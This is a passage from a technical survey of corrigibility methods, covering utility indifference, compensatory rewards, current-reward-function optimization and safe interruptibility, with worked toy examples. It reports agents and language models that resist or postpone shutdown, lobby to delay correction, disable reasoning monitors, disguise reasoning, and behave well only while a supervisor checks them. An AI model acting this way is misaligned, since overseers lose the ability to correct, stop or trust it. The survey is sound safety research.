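According to Theorem 17 in the paper, the agent acts optimally for R up to the change and optimally for R′ after it. The second half is simple, because once the agent has received C, nothing it does can alter the payment. Only R′ is left to maximize. For the first half, consider what the agent expects before the change:

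expected R′ + expected C

= expected V(R′) + expected V\*(R) − expected V(R′)

= expected V\*(R)

Everything that depends on R′ cancels. The agent can raise its expected total only by putting itself in a position to do well under R, so it acts as if R would stay in force. Carey and Everitt explain that if a second utility function for shutdown replaces R′, then until the agent receives the shutdown instruction, it acts as if no shutdown could come.

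Armstrong proved in 2015 that if the agent can gain a little now or more later, it will wait, even if it knows that its goal will have changed by then. Suppose the vacuum cleaner can collect 5 grams of dust from the hall now or 6 grams in an hour, but not both, and the owner will install the quiet function in half an hour. The vacuum cleaner waits for the 6 grams, but by the end of the hour it is following the quiet function and may leave the dust there.

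### The wristband robot

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate corrective rewards with a robot that works at a concert venue. Half the guests are under 18 and may not buy alcohol. At the door, the robot can give a guest a wristband that marks them as an adult, refuse them one, or check their ID. Guests look their age group two times out of three. A human checks 1 percent of the guests whose ID the robot didn't check, corrects any mistakes and deducts 1 point from the robot for each. The robot also loses 1 point whenever it checks an ID, because the venue doesn't want to hassle its guests. Later the robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without.

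If the door reward were all that mattered, the robot would give wristbands to people who look like adults. It would be wrong about a third of the time, and the human would catch 1 percent of those mistakes, so it would lose an average of 1/300 of a point per person. Checking everyone's ID would reduce its reward by a full point.

The robot behaves differently if it maximizes the sum of the two rewards. Suppose it continues to give wristbands only to people who look like adults. Half the people end up with wristbands, so it earns an average of 1/2 at the bar and expects

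1/2 − 1/300 = 149/300

or just under half a point per person. Suppose instead it gives everyone a wristband. Half of them shouldn't have one, so the human catches a mistake with 1 person in 200. The robot loses a point for that person and doesn't sell them a drink, but it sells a drink to everyone else:

199/200 − 1/200 = 99/100

The second policy is worth almost twice as much, so the robot hands out wristbands to children in order to sell them drinks.

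To prevent this, the designers can treat the move from the door to the bar as a change of reward function. The door reward is R, the bar reward is R′, and the robot receives the corrective reward in between. The definitions give these values for each possible result at the door:

| Result at the door | Door reward | Expected bar reward | Payment | Bar reward plus payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wristband, no penalty | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
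| No wristband, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human removes a wristband, penalty | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Human adds a wristband, penalty | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The last column always matches the door reward. An extra wristband still earns a point at the bar, but the payment cancels it. The robot now expects −1/200 per person if it gives everyone a wristband and −1/300 if it gives them only to people who look like adults, so it chooses the second policy. At the bar, the payment is already settled, and the robot serves everyone with a wristband.

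The payment removes the robot's motive to hand out extra wristbands, but it doesn't improve the robot's judgment. About a third of the people with wristbands are still under 18, because under the door reward, checking IDs loses the robot more reward than it gains.

The same paper has other indifference methods, including rewards that depend on events the agent can't influence and rewards that make it act as if an event could never happen.

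### Fixed and calculated payments

The designers might prefer to fix the payment in advance. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, shows why this is difficult, using a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, the public decides that petrol car production should stop and presses a button. The agent then loses 2 points for each petrol car it builds. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby the public to press the button earlier or later.

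Without compensation, the agent lobbies for a delay. In the simulations where its lobbying is most effective, it puts the decision off beyond the end of the 25-step run. Raising the reward for electric cars after the button press can stop the lobbying, but only if the new value is exactly right. At 2 points per electric car, the agent doesn't lobby. At 1.5 it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. The designers would have to find the right value before starting the agent, because if they waited until the button press, the agent would have a reason to lobby over the value too.

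Holtman credits Armstrong with the insight that the agent itself can calculate the right compensating reward when the button is pressed. With this reward, the agent no longer lobbies at any of the levels of influence Holtman compares, and the public presses the button after step 6 each time. Holtman's agent predicts its simple world perfectly, so these runs confirm the algebra but don't test an agent that has to learn.

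*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) applies a safety layer to an agent whose goals people can revise repeatedly through a special terminal. The layer partly, and sometimes fully, suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate those revisions.

### Changes of policy

People may also want to override what an agent does without changing its reward function. For example, the owner might hold the vacuum cleaner still while a child crosses the room. Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, gives a general formula that covers both kinds of change. If the agent has reward function R₀ and policy π₀, and someone wants to give it reward function R₁ and policy π₁, the payment is

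V(R₀ | π₀) − V(R₁ | π₁)

V is the agent's own estimate of the reward it will get under that policy. When the reward function changes, this is the corrective reward again. When only the policy changes, R₀ and R₁ are the same, and the added reward makes up the difference in V between the policy the agent would have followed and the one someone imposes on it.

This difference is zero for Q-learning, because its estimates don't depend on what the agent actually does next. SARSA's estimates do, so if the owner often stops the robot in the hall, a SARSA robot may learn that the hall is a bad place and start to avoid it.

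Armstrong and O'Rourke give the correction for SARSA:

C = αγ[Q(s′, a) − Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the state the agent has reached, a is the action it would have taken there, and a′ is the action it takes under the override. Q is the agent's estimate of each action's value. The learning rate α controls how far one experience shifts an estimate, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the robot values cleaning the hall at 8 points and standing still there at 2, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting. The correction is 0.1 × (8 − 2) = 0.6, which makes the robot learn as if it had gone on cleaning.

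*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes an environment for testing safe interruptibility, in which an agent can step on a button that disables interruptions. The paper classifies Q-learning as safely interruptible and SARSA as unsafe, though a simple modification can sometimes make SARSA safe.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a method related to utility indifference that avoids estimating what the new goal will be worth. The method first lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so the agent has no reason to spend effort preventing updates in other ways. It then changes the reward so that, for each action, the agent immediately receives the long-term reward it would expect under its original goal if it took that action and refused all updates. The agent receives this amount whether or not it refuses, plus a small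 bonus if it accepts. It maximizes only this immediate reward.

Suppose the bonus is 0.1 points, and the vacuum cleaner can still block the quiet update by giving up an hour of cleaning:

| | Refuses updates | Accepts updates |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans all day | 40 | 40.1 |
| Spends an hour blocking the update | 35 | 35.1 |

The robot's best choice is to clean all day and accept the update. Armstrong's agent is indifferent to the change, but Hudson's slightly prefers to accept it. The design works only if blocking the update loses the robot some reward. If it lost nothing, the robot would have no reason not to block the update, so Hudson recommends making sure that disrupting the update system reduces the robot's reward at least slightly.

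Hudson proves that the transformed agent is corrigible, meaning it has no incentive to avoid updates sent through the designated channels. Until the first update request, it also serves its original goal as well as an agent that pursues that goal directly. The result applies to goals that assign no value to their own survival, and it assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions but not to its goal.

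Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson warned them in the prompt that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When Hudson told the models to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 percent of the time. When Hudson gave them the transformed version of the goal, they disabled it 1 percent of the time. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 percent to 0.1 percent.

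This is evidence that the models can follow a description of the transformed goal, but Hudson didn't train them to pursue it. They also kept cheating about 92 percent of the time, as the theory predicts, because the transformation changes only how an agent responds to updates.

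## When the two methods choose alike and when they differ

A TI-ignoring agent accepts correction because it plans without considering the change to its reward function, while a compensated agent does so because Armstrong's compensatory reward makes up for the change. Under certain conditions, these two agents choose the same action at every step. A TI-considering agent also uses current-RF optimization, but it often chooses differently from both.

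### One decision, four agents

Suppose a cleaning robot can vacuum and mop. Its current reward function, u, rewards only vacuuming, and the robot can earn 10 points under u this evening. There is a 50 percent chance that the owner will replace u with a corrected function, v, which rewards only mopping. The robot would then mop all evening, earning 4 points under v and none under u.

The robot can do its work and leave the decision to the owner. It can also prevent the correction, cause it, or rewrite its reward function to give it 100 points for no work. After a rewrite, it stops working and the owner doesn't correct it. These last three actions each take time, which reduces the robot's reward by 0.4 points under any function. A compensated robot receives 10 − 4 = 6 points if the owner installs v.

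This table is an illustration with invented numbers. It gives the points that each kind of agent would expect from each option:

| | Proceed | Avoid correction | Cause correction | Rewrite the function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent maximizing observed reward | 7 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 99.6 |
| TI-considering agent | 5 | 9.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| TI-ignoring agent | 10 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Compensated agent | 10 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 99.6, 9.6 or −0.4 |

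The agent that maximizes observed reward scores each point by the reward function in force when it receives that point. If it proceeds, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 points. The TI-considering agent scores everything by u, which gives no points for an evening of mopping, so it expects 0.5 × 10 = 5 points if it proceeds. The TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would vacuum all evening whatever happens to its reward function, so it expects 10 points minus any points lost to interference. The compensated agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (4 + 6) = 10 points if it proceeds and 4 + 6 − 0.4 = 9.6 points if it causes the correction.

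The value the compensated agent expects from rewriting its reward function depends on which function it uses to judge the rewrite and on whether the payment covers rewrites. If the agent counts whatever reward the rewritten function gives, it expects 99.6 when the payment covers only the owner's correction. When the payment also covers rewrites, it equals 10 − 100 = −90, and the agent expects 9.6. If the agent judges the rewrite by its current function, it expects an evening without any work and a value of −0.4.

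The results don't depend on the 50 percent chance. If the owner installs v with probability p, the agent that maximizes observed reward expects 10 − 6p points from proceeding, so it prefers to avoid the correction once p exceeds about 7 percent. The TI-considering agent expects 10 − 10p because it counts no points for the mopping, so it starts to resist at 4 percent. The TI-ignoring and compensated agents expect 10 points whatever p is.

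The TI-ignoring and compensated agents reliably proceed only if interfering with the correction loses them reward. If it lost them nothing, avoiding or causing the correction would be worth exactly as much as proceeding, and they might do any of the three. Holtman tested this in the simulated car factory by letting the compensated agent press or disable its own stop button. When either action reduced car production in that step by 1 percent, the agent left the button alone. When neither affected production, the agent was indifferent between pressing the button, disabling it and leaving it alone. When either raised production by 1 percent, the agent pressed or disabled the button.

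### Why ignoring and compensating lead to the same choice

We can derive the agreement from published results by backward induction, working from the end of the run back to the present. Let V\*(u) be the most reward, as measured by u, that the robot could still expect from the situation it has reached if u stayed in force. Let V(v) be the reward, as measured by v, that it will get from the same situation.

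1. Just after a correction, the payment is settled, so the compensated robot acts as a TI-ignoring robot would with v as its current function.
2. At the moment of correction, the robot can expect V(v) from its new function and V\*(u) − V(v) from the payment. These add up to V\*(u), as if no correction had come.
3. At the decision before that, each action may lead to a correction or to no correction. If the correction changes only the reward function, both branches are worth the same V\*(u). The average is p × V\*(u) + (1 − p) × V\*(u) = V\*(u), so the probability of correction drops out.
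4. The compensated robot therefore ranks its actions by what u pays for them now plus the V\*(u) of the situation they lead to. The TI-ignoring robot ranks its actions in the same way, because it plans as if it would serve u until the end. The same reasoning applies to every earlier decision.

Armstrong and O'Rourke proved their theorem on corrective rewards for a single change at a fixed time. Holtman proved in 2020 that the result also holds when people can change the reward function repeatedly and at any step. In that proof, an agent that receives corrective rewards and has n steps left always expects the same reward it could have expected under the function in force one step earlier. This is true when no steps are left, because both amounts are zero, and if it is true for n steps, it is also true for n + 1. The two parts of the corrective reward don't depend on the agent's next action,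 so they can't affect which action is best. The agent therefore always takes the action that would be best if its current function never changed. A TI-ignoring agent, as Everitt and colleagues define it, takes the same action.

Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar comparison between two agents that receive their reward function through an input terminal. Each can use a step either to make 10 paperclips or to enter a new function that awards 10^10000 points. The first agent scores each future step by whatever function the terminal will then hold, so it enters the new function. It would fight the people guarding the terminal even with only a 1 percent chance of winning.

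For the second agent, Holtman redraws the diagram the agent plans with so that today's function scores every later step and later functions no longer influence later actions. This is TI-ignoring current-RF optimization under another name. The agent would lose 10 paperclips and gain nothing by entering the huge function, so it makes the paperclips. Holtman states that it behaves exactly like the compensated agent from 2020.

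### What the agreement depends on

The payment must exactly match the agent's own estimates in the situation it has reached. An error would give the compensated agent, unlike the TI-ignoring agent, a reason to seek or avoid correction.

The compensation rule must also recognize the event that changes the reward function. Suppose the owner installs v through a maintenance port that the rule doesn't recognize. A compensated robot that counts observed reward then expects 7 points from proceeding and 9.6 from avoiding the owner, while the TI-ignoring robot still expects 10 from proceeding. In Holtman's 2020 design, the terminal sends the agent both its current function and the previous step's, and the agent receives compensation whenever the two differ. The proof assumes that the terminal reports the earlier function correctly.

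Both robots can resist a correction that affects more than the reward function. Suppose the owner has to carry the robot downstairs to install v, and the robot could earn only 9 points by u from there. The payment then brings the corrected branch up to 9 instead of 10. Proceeding is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5, so the compensated robot prefers to avoid the owner, which is worth 9.6. The TI-ignoring robot makes the same choice because it also foresees the trip downstairs.

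*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes this problem for shutdown. If the compensation equals what the agent would expect to receive once it reaches the state where someone can press the button, the agent may still have a reason to avoid that state. The paper suggests setting the compensation to what the agent would expect to receive if it avoided shutdown altogether. With that amount, the compensated robot would let the owner carry it downstairs, but the TI-ignoring robot would still avoid the trip.

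A correction may also carry information. Suppose the owner installs v only after spilling water in the kitchen. A robot that knows about the spill can get more reward under u, because it won't waste time trying to vacuum a wet floor. The compensation depends on V\*(u) in the situation the robot has reached, including what it has just learned, so the compensated robot may have a reason to make the owner decide early. The TI-ignoring robot has no such reason, because it plans as if it would never observe its later reward functions.

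Holtman's 2019 paper describes a stranger case, in which the world reacts to the function inside the agent. The agent in the car factory has one large function that contains u, v and the compensation rule. To work out the compensation, it calculates how well an agent with only v would score. It can therefore gain by building a device that checks which function the agent has and sabotages electric car production if it finds v alone. The device goes off only in the calculation, where it lowers that score and so increases the compensation. In one simulation, the agent builds the device and then lobbies for an earlier button press. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't calculate compensation, so the device would be useless to it. Holtman also gives a more complex compensation rule that solves this problem.

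Hudson objects more broadly that Holtman's payment runs into an issue similar to that of an earlier method by Orseau and Armstrong, which works only if the description of the world leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals. This objection seems only partly right. Holtman's 2020 model includes the signal that carries the reward function, but the agent is indifferent to who controls the signal only if the signal affects the rest of the world solely through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues make much the same assumption when they require the reward function to be private.

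### A fault they share

Because the two agents choose alike, they can also go wrong in the same way. In a second version of the car factory, Holtman assumes that people will sabotage the petrol car machinery if the factory is still building petrol cars three steps after they change the agent's reward function. The compensated agent never faces this sabotage because it switches to electric cars as soon as its function changes. But its compensatory reward depends on how much reward an agent that kept building petrol cars would receive, and the sabotage reduces that amount. Changing the function later would delay the hypothetical sabotage, so the agent may gain by lobbying to postpone the change.

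In the simulations, the agent lobbies when each lobbying action can delay the correction by between 0.4 and 0.8 steps, but not when the delay per action is 0.3 steps or less, or 1 step or more.

A TI-ignoring agent in the same factory would have the same reason to lobby. It plans as if it would go on building petrol cars after the correction, so it also expects the sabotage. This doesn't contradict Everitt and colleagues' claim that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, because the agent would be trying to postpone the sabotage and would delay the correction as a side effect.

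### Structural differences

Current-RF optimization changes how the agent evaluates its plans, while compensation changes the quantity that the agent maximizes. The TI-ignoring agent's causal influence diagram contains no path from its later reward function to the reward. The compensated agent's diagram still contains such paths, but the effects along them cancel out. Holtman's 2020 diagram of the compensated agent also fitted the agent without compensation, so it couldn't show what made the compensated agent safer. For this reason, Holtman later called compensation the more opaque construction. People checking a TI-ignoring design can look for a missing arrow in the diagram, but for a compensated design they also have to check that the effects cancel numerically.

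The two methods also differ in which changes they cover. A current-RF agent scores every future by its current reward function, even if the owner, a stranger, a power surge or the agent itself later changes that function, so the designers don't have to list these possibilities. Compensation covers only the events that the designers name. They might forget one, but they can also choose which changes to compensate for. For example, they could compensate the robot for its owner's corrections and leave it with a reason to keep strangers away from its program, whereas the TI-ignoring robot would make no effort to prevent either kind of change. Compensation can also cover events that don't change the reward function, such as the explosion in Armstrong's original example.

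A compensated agent needs an estimate of V(v), in the same units as V\*(u), to calculate the compensation, while a TI-ignoring agent doesn't need to estimate its reward under v at all. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that adding up rewards from different functions requires two contested assumptions: that a sum over time is a sensible measure of how well things go, and that we can compare the rewards of one person or agent at different times even though its preferences have changed.

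With an exact payment, the owner doesn't need to decide how much vacuuming a clean kitchen floor is worth. If the owner multiplied all of v's rewards by 10, mopping would earn 40 points, the payment would become 10 − 40 = −30, and the total would still be 10. An agent that simply maximizes observed reward would try to avoid the correction if the evening's mopping earned 4 points, but would rather cause it if the mopping earned 40.

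### Placing compensation on top of current-RF optimization

Compensation requires a stable evaluator, which means that something must go on counting the payment after the change. If the owner's update replaced the robot's entire reward function, the payment rule would disappear with it. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that their compensated reward isn't stable, because an agent could delete the payment without gaining or losing any expected reward. They suggest leaving the agent a small fraction, ε, of the new function's value by changing the payment to

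V\*(R) − (1 − ε)V(R′)

If ε is 0.01, the cleaning robot expects 10.04 points after a correction instead of 10. It therefore slightly prefers being corrected, but not enough to give up 0.4 points to cause a correction.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) objects that corrective rewards are not robust if the agent or its environment can alter the utility function. One answer is to combine the two methods, as Holtman's 2020 design does. In it, a permanent "container" function reads the current goal, or "payload", from the input terminal and adds the payment whenever the payload changes. People correct the agent by replacing the payload, so the container always remains in place to count the payment.

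In the 2019 version of the design, current-RF optimization gives the agent a reason to protect the container, which includes the payment rule, because the agent is TI-considering with respect to it. The payment removes the agent's reason to resist a change of payload. The cleaning robot would expect 10 points from proceeding, 9.6 from avoiding or causing the correction, and −0.4 from rewriting its own function, so it would let the owner correct it and would have a strong reason not to rewrite the function.

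Holtman's simulations show the agent protecting its function in this way. At one step before the button press, the agent can change the value of an electric car. It is indifferent to new values of 0.5 and 1.5, because petrol cars would still score higher, at 2 points. It rejects a value of 2 or more, which could lead it to build electric cars instead.

A large enough bribe can still defeat this protection, however. In another simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it deletes the payment rule. The agent turns down 4 cars but accepts 6, and then lobbies to delay the button press. When Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, the agent turns down 5,004 cars but accepts 5,006. A very large penalty would cause other problems. The agent might devote a lot of resources to protecting its function from unlikely dangers such as giant meteorites,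 and anyone who threatened to modify the function could extort cars from it.

The combined design also limits what people can correct. They can replace the payload as often as they like, but the agent protects the container, just as any TI-considering agent protects its reward function. If the designers made a mistake in the container's compensation rule, the agent would have a reason to stop them from fixing it.

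## Shutdown: a new goal, an overridden action or an event in the world

The owner of the robot vacuum cleaner could stop it by changing its goal, using a new reward function that rewards returning to the dock and switching off. The owner could also override its actions with a command that takes over the motors and drives it to the dock, or change only the state of the world by pulling out the battery. The robot ends up off each time, but whether it has a reason to prevent this depends on the method.

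Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the owner will stop the robot in the morning, before it has collected anything. It would collect 40 grams in a full day, or 35 if it first spent an hour making sure that nobody could stop it. This table gives the points each agent would expect if it left the owner alone:

| | New goal | Override | Battery removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-considering agent | 20 | 20 | 20 |
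| TI-ignoring agent | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Agent compensated for that kind of stop | 40 | 40 | 40 |

An agent that expects less than 35 points does better by preventing the stop. The TI-considering robot always has a reason to resist, the compensated robot never does, and the TI-ignoring robot resists only the removal of its battery. The override column slightly extends the published definitions, which cover changes to the reward function. Its entries rest on the assumption that the TI-considering robot foresees its forced actions and that the TI-ignoring robot plans as if it will carry out every action it chooses.

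### Shutdown as a new goal

Soares and colleagues model shutdown in three steps. The agent takes an action a₁. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation o that reveals which they did. The agent then takes a second action, a₂. The programmers have two utility functions. U_N, for normal operation, is their first attempt to describe what they want and may contain mistakes, and U_S rewards shutting down.

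The aim is to combine U_N and U_S into a single function U. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should neither prevent nor cause a press. Any new agents it builds should obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise it should maximize U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that this can go wrong if U_S pays too little or too much. Suppose the vacuum cleaner expects 40 points from a normal day and c points from shutting down, and the owner will press the button with probability 50 percent. By giving up 2 points of cleaning, the robot can lower that probability to 10 percent or raise it to 90 percent. It expects:

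Leaving the button alone: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × c

Preventing a press: 0.9 × 38 + 0.1 × c

Causing a press: 0.1 × 38 + 0.9 × c

The robot does best by preventing a press if c is below 35.5, and by causing one if c is above 40.5. If it lost only 0.2 points by interfering, c would have to be between 39.55 and 40.05 for it to leave the button alone. A fixed value of c won't stay right for long, because the score the robot can expect changes as it works. If it found a burst bag of flour and could now expect 60 points from the day, it would again have a reason to keep people away from the button.

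Soares and colleagues therefore adapt Armstrong's compensation and add a correction term, f:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

Here f is the usual compensatory reward, the value expected without the event minus the value expected with it. If shutting down earns 10 points, f is 40 − 10 = 30. After the robot finds the flour, f rises to 50.

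Like Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward, f is fixed once the change comes, so after the button is pressed the agent acts on U_S alone and shuts down. Before that, it chooses a₁ exactly as a U_N agent would if it believed nobody would press the button. In a run with many steps, f needs a separate bonus and penalty for every possible history so far.

A TI-ignoring agent behaves in much the same way without f if pressing the button switches its reward function from U_N to U_S. The size of the rewards under U_S doesn't matter as long as shutting down scores highest. The two agents can differ if presses tend to coincide with good or bad luck, because the button agent's expectation is conditional on nobody pressing the button. The button agent may then have a reason to arrange presses, which the TI-ignoring agent doesn't have.

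Neither agent will give up points to make sure that the machines it builds can be stopped. Suppose the vacuum cleaner is writing the software for a mopping robot. Adding a working stop command would take time and reduce the day's cleaning from 40 points to 39. If the mopping robot kept running after a shutdown, U_S would be −1,000 instead of 10. With the stop command, the vacuum cleaner expects 10 + (39 − 10) = 39 points after a press. Without it, the correction term grows to 40 + 1,000, and the vacuum cleaner expects −1,000 + 1,040 = 40. It therefore leaves out the command, however large the penalty in U_S. The TI-ignoring robot also leaves it out, because U_N is 40 without the command and 39 with it. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids this failure, but that it still leads agents to act as if they had false beliefs and to take bad gambles.

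Both methods also need someone to write U_S, and Soares and colleagues think this is hard. If an agent is constructing a building, dropping control of its heavy machinery could endanger people nearby. Taking the building down might require parts of the agent to stay active for days.

### Language models that receive a request to stop

An agent built on a language model often receives a shutdown order as text and then chooses whether to stop. This resembles a change of goal more than an overridden action, but the tests so far haven't involved models with a correction term or a TI-ignoring objective.

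In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of coding agents and had seven models respond. The models could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check the request's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8 percent of the time on a set of software bugs, 3.6 percent on command-line tasks and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7 percent on the command-line tasks.

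Some responses questioned whether the request was genuine, but in the developer sessions, 61 percent of failures came after the signature check had confirmed it. Other responses put the task first, and these made up 12 to 26 percent of failures, depending on the setting. When a request mentioned that the token budget was almost used up, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An agent that judged everything by U_N would also act this way, but a model's stated reasons don't establish what it is optimizing.

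Without the signature check, Qwen's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5 percent, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0 to 23 percent. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown orders in files that the models read during a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Qwen obeyed none. Current-RF optimization and utility indifference affect what an agent has reason to do about a shutdown order, but they don't help it tell a real order from a fake one.

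*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an instruction to allow shutdown is only one more consideration for a model to weigh, however firmly developers phrase it. In tests by Schlatter and colleagues, models resisted more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. *The Law of Stop* also points out that a model's resistance has no effect until the surrounding program executes the model's output. Developers can therefore override the model, rather than ask it to comply, by making that program stop executing commands.

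### Shutdown as an override

An override works whatever the agent's goal is, but an agent that keeps learning may learn to avoid it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. If the robot treats these interventions as part of its task, it has more reason to stay indoors, even though its designers consider the boxes outside more important.

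Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to impose the interruption on the robot's policy instead of its environment, so that it looks as if the robot itself had decided to act differently. If π is the robot's own policy and π_INT is the policy that takes over, the probability of an action a is

θI × π_INT(a) + (1 − θI) × π(a)

I indicates whether the agent should be interrupted, for example because someone has pressed a red button. θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect.

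Designers can add interruptions to any policy, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes, but the interruptions may change what the agent learns. A policy is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it comes ever closer to doing what would be best if nobody interrupted the agent again. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016), utility indifference in the button model makes an agent indifferent to people changing its goals, whereas a safely interruptible agent is indifferent to people intervening in its everyday activities.

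Orseau and Armstrong show with a small example that maximizing reward isn't enough. Suppose a robot can earn 0.9 points a step in the bedroom or 1 point a step by working in the hall, and each step counts half as much as the one before. The bedroom is worth 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 1.8 and the hall is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2. If people force the robot out of the hall at least half the time, for no reward, the hall is worth at most 1.75. A robot that takes the interruptions into account then stays in the bedroom, where nobody interrupts it, while a safely interruptible robot keeps going to the hall.

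Q-learning and SARSA respond differently to such interruptions. After receiving a reward r, each moves its estimate of an action's value toward a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best next action)

SARSA: r + γ × (value of the next action the agent actually takes)

The forced action enters SARSA's target but not Q-learning's, so only a SARSA robot learns to avoid the hall. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and that SARSA in general is not. Their modified version of SARSA, Safe Sarsa, replaces the forced action in the target with one drawn from the robot's own policy.

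The agent has to keep trying every action, but if an interruption always takes effect in some situation, the agent may never learn what its other actions would do there. The proof therefore keeps θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect, below 1 and lets it rise gradually. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong give, θ can be 1 − 1/√n on the agent's nth visit to a state. An interruption then takes effect 90 percent of the time on the hundredth visit and 99 percent on the ten-thousandth. This is unreliable for an emergency stop, and they leave open whether θ could rise faster.

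"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that an idealized agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate can be made safely interruptible. Great capability therefore doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption. The paper leaves open whether the result extends to all algorithms, including those that search directly for a high-scoring policy. Scheduled interruptions may also need a completely different solution, according to the paper. If a robot's owner switches it off at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that plans as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to do so.

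### Which algorithms resist an override

Everitt and colleagues point out that Orseau and Armstrong define safe interruptibility without explaining what it implies for the agent's incentives. Langlois and Everitt address this with a more general model in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). They add a function to the standard description of an environment that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's whole policy. The function can represent a person with a stop button, a filter that blocks dangerous actions, or a damaged motor.

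An agent can escape modifications to its actions by steering toward states where they are less restrictive, for example by disabling an off switch or hiding from its supervisor. It can also change its policy to one that looks acceptable to the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt show that Q-learning has no incentive to do either, because it converges to the policy that would be best without any modification. One version of SARSA, "Virtual Sarsa", updates on an action drawn from the agent's own policy and ignores modifications, as Q-learning does. The other, "Empirical Sarsa", updates on the executed action and has an incentive to steer toward less restrictive states. Methods that search for the policy with the highest total reward have both incentives.

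In the test environment, the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In the simulated task, it earns 0 points for completing the task honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward function. In the real task, it earns 2 for honest work and 3 for the exploit. Before the real task, a supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If it would use the exploit, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent loses 3 points. The environment reverses the agent's choice of task 10 percent of the time.

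Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the rules:

| Algorithm | Task it chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
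| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

The evolution strategy, which searches for high-scoring policies by trial and error, learned to behave well in the simulation so that the supervisor would let it cheat in reality. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least. An agent that behaved honestly in both tasks would average 1.8, so these two algorithms, which ignore oversight, give up a lot of reward. Langlois and Everitt still consider them arguably the best choices, because their behavior shows the supervisor the flaw in the reward function.

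Scoring the future by today's reward function, as current-RF optimization does, doesn't by itself determine how an agent responds to an override. The designers must also make the agent plan or learn as if its chosen actions will be carried out.

### Shutdown as an event in the world

When the owner pulls out the battery, the robot's reward function still pays one point per gram, and its program may still select "clean the hall" as the best action. It collects no dust because it has no power. A TI-ignoring robot predicts this as well as any other robot does, since it ignores only changes to its reward function. Everitt and colleagues' claim about TI-ignoring agents rules out a reason to influence that function, but leaves this path in place:

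action → battery stays in → dust collected → reward by today's function

The robot therefore has a reason to guard its battery, just as it has a reason to avoid falling down the stairs. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) notes that reinforcement learners have the same kind of reason to disable a kill switch, or the person who operates it. The paper proposes moving the agent into a simulation when someone interrupts it, so that it believes it is still working and earning reward.

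Compensation can cover the removal of the battery just as it covers Armstrong's explosion, so a compensated robot has no reason to spend an hour guarding the battery.

### The off-switch gridworld

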